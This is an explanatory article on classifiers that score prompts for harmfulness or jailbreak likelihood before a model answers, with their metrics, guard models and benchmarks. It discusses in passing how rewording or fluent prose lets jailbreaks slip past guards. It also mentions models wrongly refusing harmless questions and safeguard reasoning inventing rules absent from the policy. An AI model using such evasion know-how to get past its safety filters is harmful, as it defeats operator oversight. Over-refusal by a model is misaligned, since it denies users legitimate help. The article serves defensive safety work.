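# Predicting whether an instruction is harmful, or will jailbreak a model, before the model answers

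## What is predicted before a model answers

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but the training sometimes fails. A jailbreak is an instruction written to make it fail. Here, "instruction" means all the text a user sends, including any text around the request itself. Companies that run these models therefore often add a second, usually smaller, model as a safety filter. Some filters read the model's response. Prompt-only classifiers score the instruction alone, before the target model (the one that would answer) starts to respond.

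A score computed before a model answers could predict whether the request is harmful or whether the exchange will produce something harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another agrees and starts to list the steps. The request is harmful in both cases, but only the second exchange produces anything harmful. A classifier that flagged the request would correctly identify what the user wanted but wrongly predict a harmful answer from the first model.

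### Harmful request, harmful response, and the odds

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation that distinguishes whether an instruction is harmful from whether it will jailbreak a model. H(x) is 1 if instruction x asks for something harmful and 0 if it does not. It is a property of the text, so a person can determine it without running a model. A harmfulness label records this value.

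Y_m(x) is 1 if target model m produces harmful text in one attempt at x, and 0 otherwise. For the Wi-Fi request, H is 1, while Y is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Luo and colleagues stress that Y also depends on the decoding policy (the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities) and on the judge (the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful). Researchers get an outcome label by running the target model and judging its response, so the label applies to that particular model, setting and judge.

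Most deployed models pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse an instruction on one attempt and comply on the next. A third quantity to predict is therefore p_m(x), the probability that Y_m(x) equals 1 over repeated attempts under the same settings. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that many instructions have a small but non-zero value, below 0.01, and that this holds even for jailbreaks that look ineffective because the model usually refuses.

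Values in the middle of the range are less common but do occur. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of words is). A judge model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed category at least once. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Its p_m(x) would be 0.40 if only full answers count as harm and 0.85 if partial answers count too, though neither figure is strictly correct because the twenty attempts mix four temperatures.

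The instability also varied by topic. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 16 of 20 attempts fell into the same category for 89% of the copyright requests, while all 15 self-harm requests reached that threshold. So a fair part of the instability occurs on requests that people disagree about when judging harm. Larsen used only plain requests, and jailbreaks may behave differently.

### What a classifier may read, and what people use it for

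*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for predicting when a language model will get a question wrong. The predictor may use the model's internal activations on the input but not the model's outputs, which is a usable definition of "before" the model answers.

Before a language model produces its first word, it runs the whole instruction through its layers once, a step called prefill. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these numbers as input. For instance, the score that Luo and colleagues studied comes from a single prefill pass. A text classifier needs no access to the target model.

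A probe uses the target model's activations, so it starts from the model's own processing of an instruction, whereas a text classifier has to learn from examples how that model will interpret it. This difference is large in practice, although in principle the activations add no information to the text, since the text and the model's weights determine them.

The obvious use is blocking. An operator scores each instruction as it arrives and stops the high ones, or, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest, sends them to a more reliable system or a human. The other use is in safety evaluation. Testers who look for a model's weak points can generate far more candidate prompts than they can afford to run and judge, so it helps to know which ones to try first. (Attackers could use the same ranking. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede this and expect that defenders, who can fix what they find before release,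 gain more.)

These uses require different quantities. An operator who wants to turn away certain requests regardless of how the model would respond needs H(x). A tester looking for failures of model m needs p_m(x), as does an operator who wants to block only requests that would succeed against m.

Small values of p_m(x) matter at volume. If n instructions each get one attempt, the probability that at least one produces harm is

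1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. A thousand instructions at p = 0.001 each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful response, though a tester who tried any one of them once would almost certainly record a refusal. Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities with the target model itself and then extrapolated the highest ones. From 900 test queries they forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten. A prompt-only classifier has the harder job of guessing each p from the instruction.

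### The limit set by random sampling

No prompt-only classifier could do better than one that had the exact value of p_m(x), because once the instruction, the model and the settings are given, the outcome depends only on a random draw that has not happened yet.

When this ideal classifier predicts the outcome of a single attempt, it is wrong with probability 1 − p if it predicts harm and with probability p if it predicts no harm. Its best policy is to predict the likelier outcome, which gives an error rate of min(p, 1 − p). That is 1% at p = 0.01, 40% at p = 0.4, and 50% at p = 0.5, which is no better than a coin flip. The average of this error over all instructions is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach, however large it is and however much data it is trained on.

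An operator can reduce this variation by running the target model with greedy decoding, so that it always takes the likeliest next word. This should push every p_m(x) to 0 or 1, and it mostly does. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single greedy attempt agreed with the majority of five in 98.7% of cases, compared with 90.3% at the highest temperature. But even under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% of requests changed category between runs. Another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, returned identical text in all five greedy runs for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of rounding differences in the graphics processors. Some of the variation also came from the judge, which gave mixed verdicts on identical responses for 9 of 154 requests to Qwen.

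The same randomness affects the labels. A single attempt is one draw from p_m(x), so two instructions with the same p of 0.5 can enter a training set with opposite labels. Averaging repeated attempts reduces this noise, but slowly. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) had the equivalent problem in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, where they estimated how often models solve mathematics problems. They averaged 50 attempts per problem for small models but only 5 for the most expensive one. If the true rate is 0.5, the standard error of the average is about 0.07 for 50 attempts and 0.22 for 5.

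### Thresholds and the base rate

Turning a classifier's score into a decision requires choosing a threshold and flagging everything above it. Recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and usually lowers precision.

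What counts as a positive depends on the label. A flagged request for harmful help is a true positive if the label is H, but a false positive if the label is Y and the model would have refused.

A common way to set the threshold is to decide what share of harmless prompts may be wrongly flagged. Luo and colleagues scored a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that 5% of them would score above it. They then measured a false positive rate of 5.7%, which is close to the target, but the method works only as long as harmless traffic resembles the sample.

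When few instructions lead to harm, a classifier with a false positive rate of 5% can still block more harmless instructions than harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues found harmful responses in about 3.6% of their 41,944 instruction–response pairs. At that rate, 10,000 instructions would include 360 that lead to harm and 9,640 that don't. A hypothetical classifier that catches 85% of the harmful cases at a 5% false positive rate would correctly flag 306 instructions, wrongly flag 482, and miss 54 harmful ones. Its precision would be 306 out of 788, or 39%.

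In the following table, only the base rate, the share of instructions that lead to harm, changes while the classifier's two rates stay the same.

| Base rate | True alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 850 | 450 | 65% |
| 3.6% | 306 | 482 | 39% |
| 1% | 85 | 495 | 15% |

So precision on a balanced test set, half harmful and half not, is a poor guide to precision in actual use. Even the 3.6% base rate is probably high for ordinary traffic, since about half of the instructions in the collection of Mishra and colleagues were labelled malicious, though most of those still got a safe response. To reach 90% precision at that base rate with the same recall, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.35%.

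Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. The classifier in the example is 94.6% accurate, but one that never flags anything would be 96.4% accurate.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Because each comparison uses one positive and one negative, AUROC does not depend on the base rate. This makes it convenient for comparing test sets, but it also tends to make a predictor look better than it is when positives are rare.

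Random sampling caps AUROC too. If p and p′ are the true probabilities for two instructions drawn at random, and π is the base rate, the best achievable value is

1 − E[min{p(1 − p′), p′(1 − p)}] / (2π(1 − π)),

where E is the average over such pairs; Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama prove this in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026). Imagine that 90% of instructions never lead to harm and the other 10% do so with probability 0.36, which gives a base rate of 3.6% again. A classifier that knew every probability exactly would have an AUROC of 0.967. It could flag the risky tenth and catch every harmful case, and its precision would still be 36%, because the instructions it flags really do come out harmless 64% of the time. The classifier of the worked example, at 39%, could not exist in that world.

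A less random target does not reliably make prediction easier. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict models' success in mathematics. For one small model, the AUROC was 0.84 when the model decoded greedily and 0.76 when the target was the majority answer of five samples. They suggest that greedy decoding removes noise from the target. For another small model, however, the AUROC was 0.68 with greedy decoding and 0.85 with the majority answer.

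AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves, is stricter about rare positives. Its chance level equals the base rate, so a value of 0.4 is poor on a balanced set but respectable when only 3.6% of cases are positive. Mishra and colleagues report a result near chance. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3, a guard (a separate text classifier for unsafe content), to predict harmful responses from the instruction and response together, then withheld the response. AUPRC was 0.052. The guard still caught 85% of the harmful cases, as in the worked example, but its precision was 7%, and these figures imply that it also flagged about 41% of the harmless cases.

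Neither measure shows whether a classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that they can be read as probabilities. If a classifier is calibrated, about 30% of the instructions it scores at 0.3 turn out positive. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores are far from the true probabilities. The harmfulness score of Luo and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out prompts, but its recalibration slope was 0.545. Ideal probabilities have a slope of 1, and a lower slope means that the scores are too extreme. A standard correction, which fits a curve from scores to observed frequencies, brought the slope to 1.019 without changing the order of the scores.

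A classifier can also be well calibrated but unable to rank prompts. One that gives every instruction a score of 0.036 is perfectly calibrated at a base rate of 3.6%, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Its Brier score (the mean squared gap between prediction and outcome, where 0 is perfect) is still low, at 0.036 × 0.964, or about 0.035. A tester who wants the twenty most promising prompts needs only the order to be right. An operator with a fixed threshold needs the scores of harmless traffic not to shift. Calibration is essential when the scores are used in the formula for aggregate risk, because a tenfold error in each p carries over directly to the result.

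## Text classifiers trained to recognise harmful instructions

Text classifiers learn from labelled examples to estimate H(x), whether an instruction asks for something harmful. The target model is not used in training, so an operator can put the same classifier in front of any model. Some classifiers are small networks that output only a score, others are language models that write a verdict, and the newest are reasoning models that apply a policy the operator has written.

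### A small encoder with a classification head

An encoder is a language model that turns text into lists of numbers and does not generate text. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* is an 86-million-parameter encoder that labels text "benign" or "malicious".

A tokenizer first splits the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words). Prompt Guard 2 takes up to 512 of them, and an operator has to cut longer inputs into pieces and score each piece. The encoder then computes a list of numbers for every token. A small added network, the classification head, condenses these lists into two numbers called logits: z₀ for the harmless label and z₁ for the harmful one. Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, in *SusFactor*, describe such a head for their own classifier, which averages the lists over all tokens and passes the average through two more layers. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits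 into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)).

The score depends only on the difference between the logits. If they are equal, the score is 0.5, and if z₁ is larger by 3, the score is 0.95.

In training, the developers adjust the network's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For N examples with labels hᵢ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), it is

L = −(1/N) Σ [hᵢ log s(xᵢ) + (1 − hᵢ) log(1 − s(xᵢ))].

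A harmful prompt scored 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one scored 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

The loss is lowest when s(x) equals the share of harmful labels among training examples like x, so the scores depend on the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the training set. Suppose half of the training examples are harmful and a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, is accurate on that mix. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful and nothing else differs, the odds fall to 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

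Meta added a second term to the loss that penalises very negative energies on benign training prompts. The standard definition of an input's energy is −log(exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)), which becomes very negative when either logit is large. The penalty is meant to keep the classifier from becoming overconfident on those prompts and then misclassifying unfamiliar kinds of harmless text.

On a private benchmark of attacks and harmless prompts from sources outside the training data, the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 in English and the second had 0.998. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.98 for the second, probably by mistake. Recall at a false positive rate of 1% rose much more, from 21.2% to 97.5%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while recall at 1% depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, and the first version evidently ranked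 some of those above most of the attacks. Meta credits the new loss, but it also enlarged the training data and narrowed the task at the same time, so comparing the two versions can't separate these causes.

### A language model that writes its verdict

Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are full language models fine-tuned to judge whether a text is harmful. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model receives a long prompt containing a task description, the safety policy and its categories, the conversation so far and the required output format. It then writes a safety level and a category for the user's latest message.

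Training uses the same kind of loss as before, now summed over the tokens of the correct answer:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer and x is everything in the prompt, including the policy.

When the model is about to give its verdict, it assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary. An operator can take the logits of the two verdict tokens, "safe" and "unsafe", as z₀ and z₁ and compute a score with the same softmax formula used for an encoder. *DARWIN* (2026) compares the verdict tokens of Google's ShieldGemma, "No" and "Yes", in a similar way. For Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, it uses only the label the guard wrote.

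If a guard chooses between two labels and always writes the likelier one, using the written label amounts to fixing the threshold at 0.5. The operator then can't trade recall against false alarms. Using the label also distorts comparisons between classifiers. Silverstein and colleagues treated WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 as giving only yes-or-no verdicts. When a classifier has only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of its recall and one minus its false positive rate. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark of 1,699 prompts labelled by people, they list AUROCs of 0.898 for WildGuard and 0.807 for Llama Guard 3, exactly what this formula gives. Both AUROCs would probably be higher if calculated from the guards' underlying scores, so it isn't fair to rank the guards against classifiers that output a continuous score.

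Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. The Qwen Team had few examples of such content, so they used disagreement between two guards to label more. They had noticed that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made a guard more permissive, as expected, since twice as many safe examples halve the odds of "unsafe". They therefore trained a strict guard and a lenient guard on one half of the data, using different proportions of safe examples, and applied both to the other half. They labelled the examples on which the guards disagreed as controversial, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. An operator can count controversial instructions as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

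### A reasoning model that applies a written policy

Fine-tuning builds one policy into a guard model's parameters, so a company with different rules may have to retrain it. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that avoid this. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer supplies the policy when the model runs. One way to do this, described on Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, is to put the policy in the system message. The model then writes out its reasoning about the text and ends its reply with a verdict of violation or safe.

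A score is harder to define here, because the verdict follows from reasoning that the model samples at random. If r is a possible chain of reasoning, the probability of an "unsafe" verdict is

P(unsafe | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(unsafe | x, r).

The softmax over the verdict tokens gives the verdict's probability only for the one chain of reasoning that the model wrote, and this is likely to be close to 0 or 1 once the reasoning has reached a conclusion. Estimating the probability averaged over all the chains the model could have written takes repeated runs. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, instead used the majority verdict of three runs.

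OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which the model applies several policies at once and scores a point only if every verdict is right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, the model that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was tuned from, 32.5%. The scores are low partly because of the scoring rule. If each input had five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.

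OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate than these models, and it recommends such classifiers for complex risks. The models' written reasoning is also an unreliable record, since it can contain rules that are not in the policy.

### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

Luo and colleagues' method from the previous section, which sets the threshold so that a chosen share of harmless prompts exceeds it, works for any classifier with a continuous score. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

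The sample needs to be large because the threshold depends on its highest-scoring prompts. A false positive rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 prompts, compared with 1 percentage point with 100. The sample also needs to contain only harmless prompts. If an operator assumes raw traffic is harmless but 1% of it is harmful, a good guard will give those prompts the highest scores, and the resulting threshold will be so high that the guard misses many harmful prompts. Karne also recalibrated the guards on a second collection of conversations, and the main results held.

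### Who decides what is harmful

People often label benchmarks by hand, but models do most of the labelling for training sets, which are much larger. Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million examples, about 41% of them prompts and the rest responses. Several Qwen models labelled the examples that had no labels, and the Qwen Team combined their votes, using a small set of human labels as a reference. The combined votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a validation set labelled by people.

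The usual measure in this field is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). It leaves out true negatives and, like precision, depends on the base rate. The hypothetical classifier of the previous section, with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate, has an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced test set and 0.53 when 3.6% of the prompts are positive. So F1 can rank guards on one dataset but can't show which of two datasets is harder.

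The policies behind the labels also differ. Qwen3Guard's policy has nine categories. Almost any policy would include several of them, such as violence, self-harm and non-violent crime. Others are the developer's choice: copyright, false claims about governments and historical events, and "unethical acts", which include insults and stereotypes that break no law.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) gives an idea of how guards perform when their categories don't match the test's. It covers 27 categories drawn from the EU AI Act, with a mix of single queries and whole conversations. The first Llama Guard had an average F1 of 0.13 and the second 0.48. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail scored 0.28 and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety 0.002. Azure's filter flagged almost nothing, more likely because its developers never meant it to cover these categories than because it failed to recognise them.

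Prompt Guard's label differs more fundamentally. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first version as a detector of direct jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in third-party material, such as a web page, that a model may carry out as though the user had written them. Meta dropped the separate injection label in the second version because it was too broad to be useful, and Chennabasappa and colleagues add that it led to many false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 flags text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or the attack is likely to work. Its output therefore estimates neither H nor Y. It should label a plain request for help with a crime benign, because the request contains no override, and label an attempt to make a chatbot drop its assigned persona malicious, even if nothing bad would follow.

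Silverstein and colleagues found that Prompt Guard 2 detects jailbreaks better than it detects harmfulness. On 338 successful jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, its AUROC was 0.946, though it missed about 80% of the jailbreaks that present the request in fluent, natural prose, because these have no telltale wording. On WildGuardTest, which labels prompts by harmfulness, its AUROC was 0.657 and its recall 27.6%. It does better at catching instructions planted in tools' output, which it was built to do. When Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ten models on 97 agent tasks containing such instructions, Prompt Guard 2 cut the rate of successful attacks from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of completed tasks fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%.

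### Scores on prompt benchmarks

Developers' papers repeatedly use the same seven English benchmarks: ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis, Aegis 2.0, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and WildGuardTest. The table gives F1 in percent for four of them and the average across all seven. The Qwen Team measured the scores in the first six rows. The next row comes from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper by the developers of a more recent family of guards, and the last comes from OpenAI.

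| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 79.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3 | 73.5 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 86.3 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
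| HaloGuard 1.0 4B | 84.5 | 87.4 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3 | 82.9 | – | – | – |

The two Qwen3Guard rows are the same model in strict and loose mode, which differ only in how they treat controversial prompts. Loose mode's F1 is 14 points higher on ToxicChat, while strict mode's is higher on the original Aegis, at 91.4 against 76.0. A ten-point gap between two guards may therefore mean only that one has a policy closer to that of the people who labelled the benchmark.

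The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for this model, but it used the better mode on each benchmark, which can't be chosen without knowing the correct answers. The two averages in the table are based on the team's own figures, but each uses the same mode on every benchmark. Both are slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

HaloGuard's average is the highest in the table. Its 0.8-billion-parameter version also reaches 90.9, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reprints both results as the best among the open guards it compares. But the developers made these measurements themselves. The strongest rival in the 2026 comparison is PolyGuard at 87.0, so the comparison can't have included Qwen3Guard's best-mode average of 90.0.

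Two of the seven benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on both. Llama Guard 3 scores 99.5 and 99.0 on them, and without them its average drops from 79.4 to 71.5. *RealGuard* (2026) weights each benchmark by its number of samples and gives Llama Guard 3 a score of 68.8 for harmful requests, with a recall of 63.4%. The guard's accuracy is much higher, at 86.5%, because most of the harmless prompts count as successes.

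Separate teams mostly get similar results for the same guard. Silverstein and colleagues measured an F1 of 88.7 for WildGuard and 76.7 for Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardTest, within 0.3 points of the Qwen Team's values. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) also reports results close to the Qwen Team's on Aegis 2.0. On ToxicChat, however, it reports an F1 of 30 for Llama Guard 3 and 26 for Llama Guard 4, while the Qwen Team reports 54 and 51. Both teams ran published models on a public benchmark, so the difference must come from details such as the guard's prompt or the version and portion of the dataset. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* also reports an overlap of at least 21.3% between training data and the Aegis 2.0 prompts in its comparison, which would inflate a score on that benchmark.

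Capable general-purpose models given a written policy score almost as well as specialised guards on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 81.0 on ToxicChat and 79.8 on OpenAI Moderation, and gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI made the larger safeguard model, scored 76.7 and 80.4. The additional training that produced the safeguard model raised scores by about 2.5 points on each benchmark.

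### False alarms on harmless text

The question "How do I kill a frozen program?" is harmless but contains a dangerous-sounding word. Röttger and colleagues' XSTest (2024) and Cui and colleagues' OR-Bench (2025) test whether language models wrongly refuse such questions. Karne cites both and notes that guard classifiers also wrongly flag them.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports XSTest F1 scores of 80.6, 84.1, 86.9 and 93.9 for four unnamed guards. Each score averages the F1 for harmful prompts and the F1 for harmless ones, so a guard that scores 84 could be flagging too many harmless prompts or missing too many harmful ones.

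Silverstein and colleagues report more informative false positive rates. They tested the classifiers at their default settings on three kinds of harmless prompts. The first is JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, which share their topics with the harmful ones. The other two come from WildGuardTest and are ordinary harmless prompts and 455 "hard negatives", which are phrased like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

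| Classifier | Harmless prompts on risky topics | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 45% | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| SusFactor | 9% | 1.0% | 24.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 4% | 1.4% | 18.9% |

All four classifiers look acceptable on ordinary prompts. The two content guards make most of their mistakes on risky topics, and the two attack detectors make most of theirs on text that looks like an attack, so each kind is too sensitive to the feature it was trained to find. WildGuard's low rate in the last column is partly due to its training data, which comes from the same collection as the test. Another injection detector, from the company ProtectAI, flagged only 0.4% of the ordinary prompts but about half of the ones phrased like jailbreaks. The first column is based on only 100 prompts, so its margins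 of error are wide, about ten percentage points either way for WildGuard.

A newer version of a guard can also miss fewer harmful texts but flag more harmless ones. On one set of inputs in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Llama Guard 3 missed 38% of the harmful texts and flagged 8% of the harmless ones, while Llama Guard 4 missed 16% and flagged 24%.

### Keywords and paraphrases

Karne cites Tasawong and colleagues (2025) for the finding that guards rely on keywords. The loss function makes this likely. If a word occurs in 30% of harmful training prompts and 1% of harmless ones, its presence multiplies the odds of harm by 30, so in a balanced training set about 97% of the prompts that contain it are harmful. A guard that gave every such prompt a score of 0.97 would do well in training, and nothing in the loss would push it to identify the actual request in the other 3%.

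Verdicts can also change when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning, a finding Karne credits to Pinneri and Louizos (2025). Reliance on keywords would be enough to cause this, since a paraphrase can add or remove a word that strongly affects the score. In Karne's own tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged between 15% and 94% of 647 harmful requests, depending on how bluntly they were worded. Even without keyword bias, a paraphrase can flip a verdict if the original score was close to the threshold.

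One remedy is to change the training data so that a word like "bomb" no longer signals harm. The Qwen Team generated harmful and harmless prompts in pairs with the same sentence structure, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. This pair keeps the guard model from treating "how to make" as a sign of harm, but "bomb" still appears only in the harmful prompt. Harmless prompts would need to contain the word too. If it appeared in 30% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, it would not change the odds that a prompt is harmful.

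Harmless examples like these are called hard negatives. Silverstein and colleagues included 25,000 of them among 68,935 training prompts and consider them critical for reducing false alarms. However, SusFactor still flagged nearly a quarter of the hard negatives in WildGuardTest (see the table above).

Hard negatives can also undo gains in recall. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, all labelled "unsafe". Recall improved on other benchmarks, but the guard also flagged more harmless text. When Karne added hard negatives from OR-Bench, the gains on the other benchmarks disappeared. Karne interprets this as the guard learning to discount indirect phrasing, a new shortcut that replaced the old one.

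Harmless requests in the same three wordings worked better. They removed the false alarms on indirect phrasing, because the wording no longer predicted the label. A further set of harmless requests containing dangerous words, again in all three wordings, halved the remaining false alarms while keeping the earlier gains. Karne combined this last set with a distillation term, an addition to the loss that usually keeps a model's outputs close to those of an earlier version, so the data may not account for all of the improvement. The experiments also involve only one guard.

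Pinneri and Louizos train a guard to give consistent verdicts across paraphrases. A guard can be consistent but wrong, for example if it gives every version of a harmful request a harmfulness score of 0.1, so this training still depends on accurate harmfulness labels.

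## Text classifiers trained on what the target model did

Text classifiers, like probes, can also learn from outcome labels, which record what a given target model did with each instruction. Such a classifier estimates p_m(x), the probability that model m produces harmful text in response to instruction x, or the probability that m refuses. An encoder with a classification head can still minimise the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, but hᵢ now records the model's behaviour instead of whether the request is harmful. Outcome labels are harder to get right than harmfulness labels, because each one depends on chance as well as on somebody's judgement of a response.

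### Making an outcome label

To make a label, a developer sends the instruction to the target model, samples one or more responses, has a judge mark them, and stores the instruction with the result. A useful record also includes the model's version, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the temperature, the number of responses, and the judge, because changing any of these can change the label.

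Suppose the judge marks k of K responses as harmful. The developer can store the rate k/K and put it into the loss in place of a 0 or 1, or store a yes or no according to the majority. Jailbreak researchers often use a looser rule and count an instruction as successful if at least one of the K responses is harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the probability of this for independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

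1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.1 and K = 8, an instruction that the model refuses nine times out of ten still has a 57% chance of entering the dataset as a successful jailbreak.

The looser rule also raises the base rate of positive labels. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat each instruction's success probability as a draw from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. In one simulation they set α to 0.4 and β to 4, so that most instructions rarely succeed and a few succeed fairly often. With these values, 9% of instructions would get a positive label after one attempt each, and 37% would under the at-least-once-in-eight rule. A classifier's precision would differ a lot between the two sets of labels, even though the instructions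 and the model are the same.

The rule doesn't affect which of two instructions ranks higher, because 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ rises with p. However, it can change the ranking of averages over sets of instructions. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts. This can happen when one method works almost every time on a few requests and never on the rest, while the other has a small chance on nearly all of them.

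### Noise from sampling

The rate measured from K responses has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the instruction's true rate. For a true rate of 0.3 and 20 responses, the standard error is about 0.10, so a measured rate from 0.1 to 0.5 would be unsurprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many responses.

| Responses per instruction | Standard error of the measured rate, if p = 0.3 | Chance of at least one success, if p = 0.1 |
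|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.16 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

Sampling more responses per instruction (a larger K) makes a recorded success rate more accurate. But if an instruction is labelled a "success" when at least one response succeeds, a larger K makes that label more likely for any instruction that succeeds only some of the time, so labels from studies with different K aren't comparable.

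Models answer most plain harmful requests consistently enough that a single response shows their usual answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one response, drawn from any of the four temperatures, matched the label based on all twenty responses 92.5% of the time. He recommends one response per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and ten when pooling temperatures.

Small samples can also make a model look more decisive than it is. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, measured how often four models refused each of 300 requests, using three wordings of each request and one response to each wording. The refusal rate for a request could therefore normally only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which limits what can be concluded from Gondil's finding that almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil takes that finding as a sign that the models'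 behaviour is rarely ambiguous.

The Beta distribution offers a correction. After k successes in K attempts, the expected success probability of an instruction is

(α + k) / (α + β + K).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4 again, three successes in five attempts give an estimate of 0.36 instead of 0.60, and one success in one attempt gives 0.26 instead of 1. The formula moves extreme rates towards the average of the whole set, especially when there are few attempts. A developer has to estimate α and β from the data. Feng and colleagues estimate them from the counts, because fitting the curve to the measured rates as if they were exact can distort it when K is small. They also warn that the fitted values apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge.

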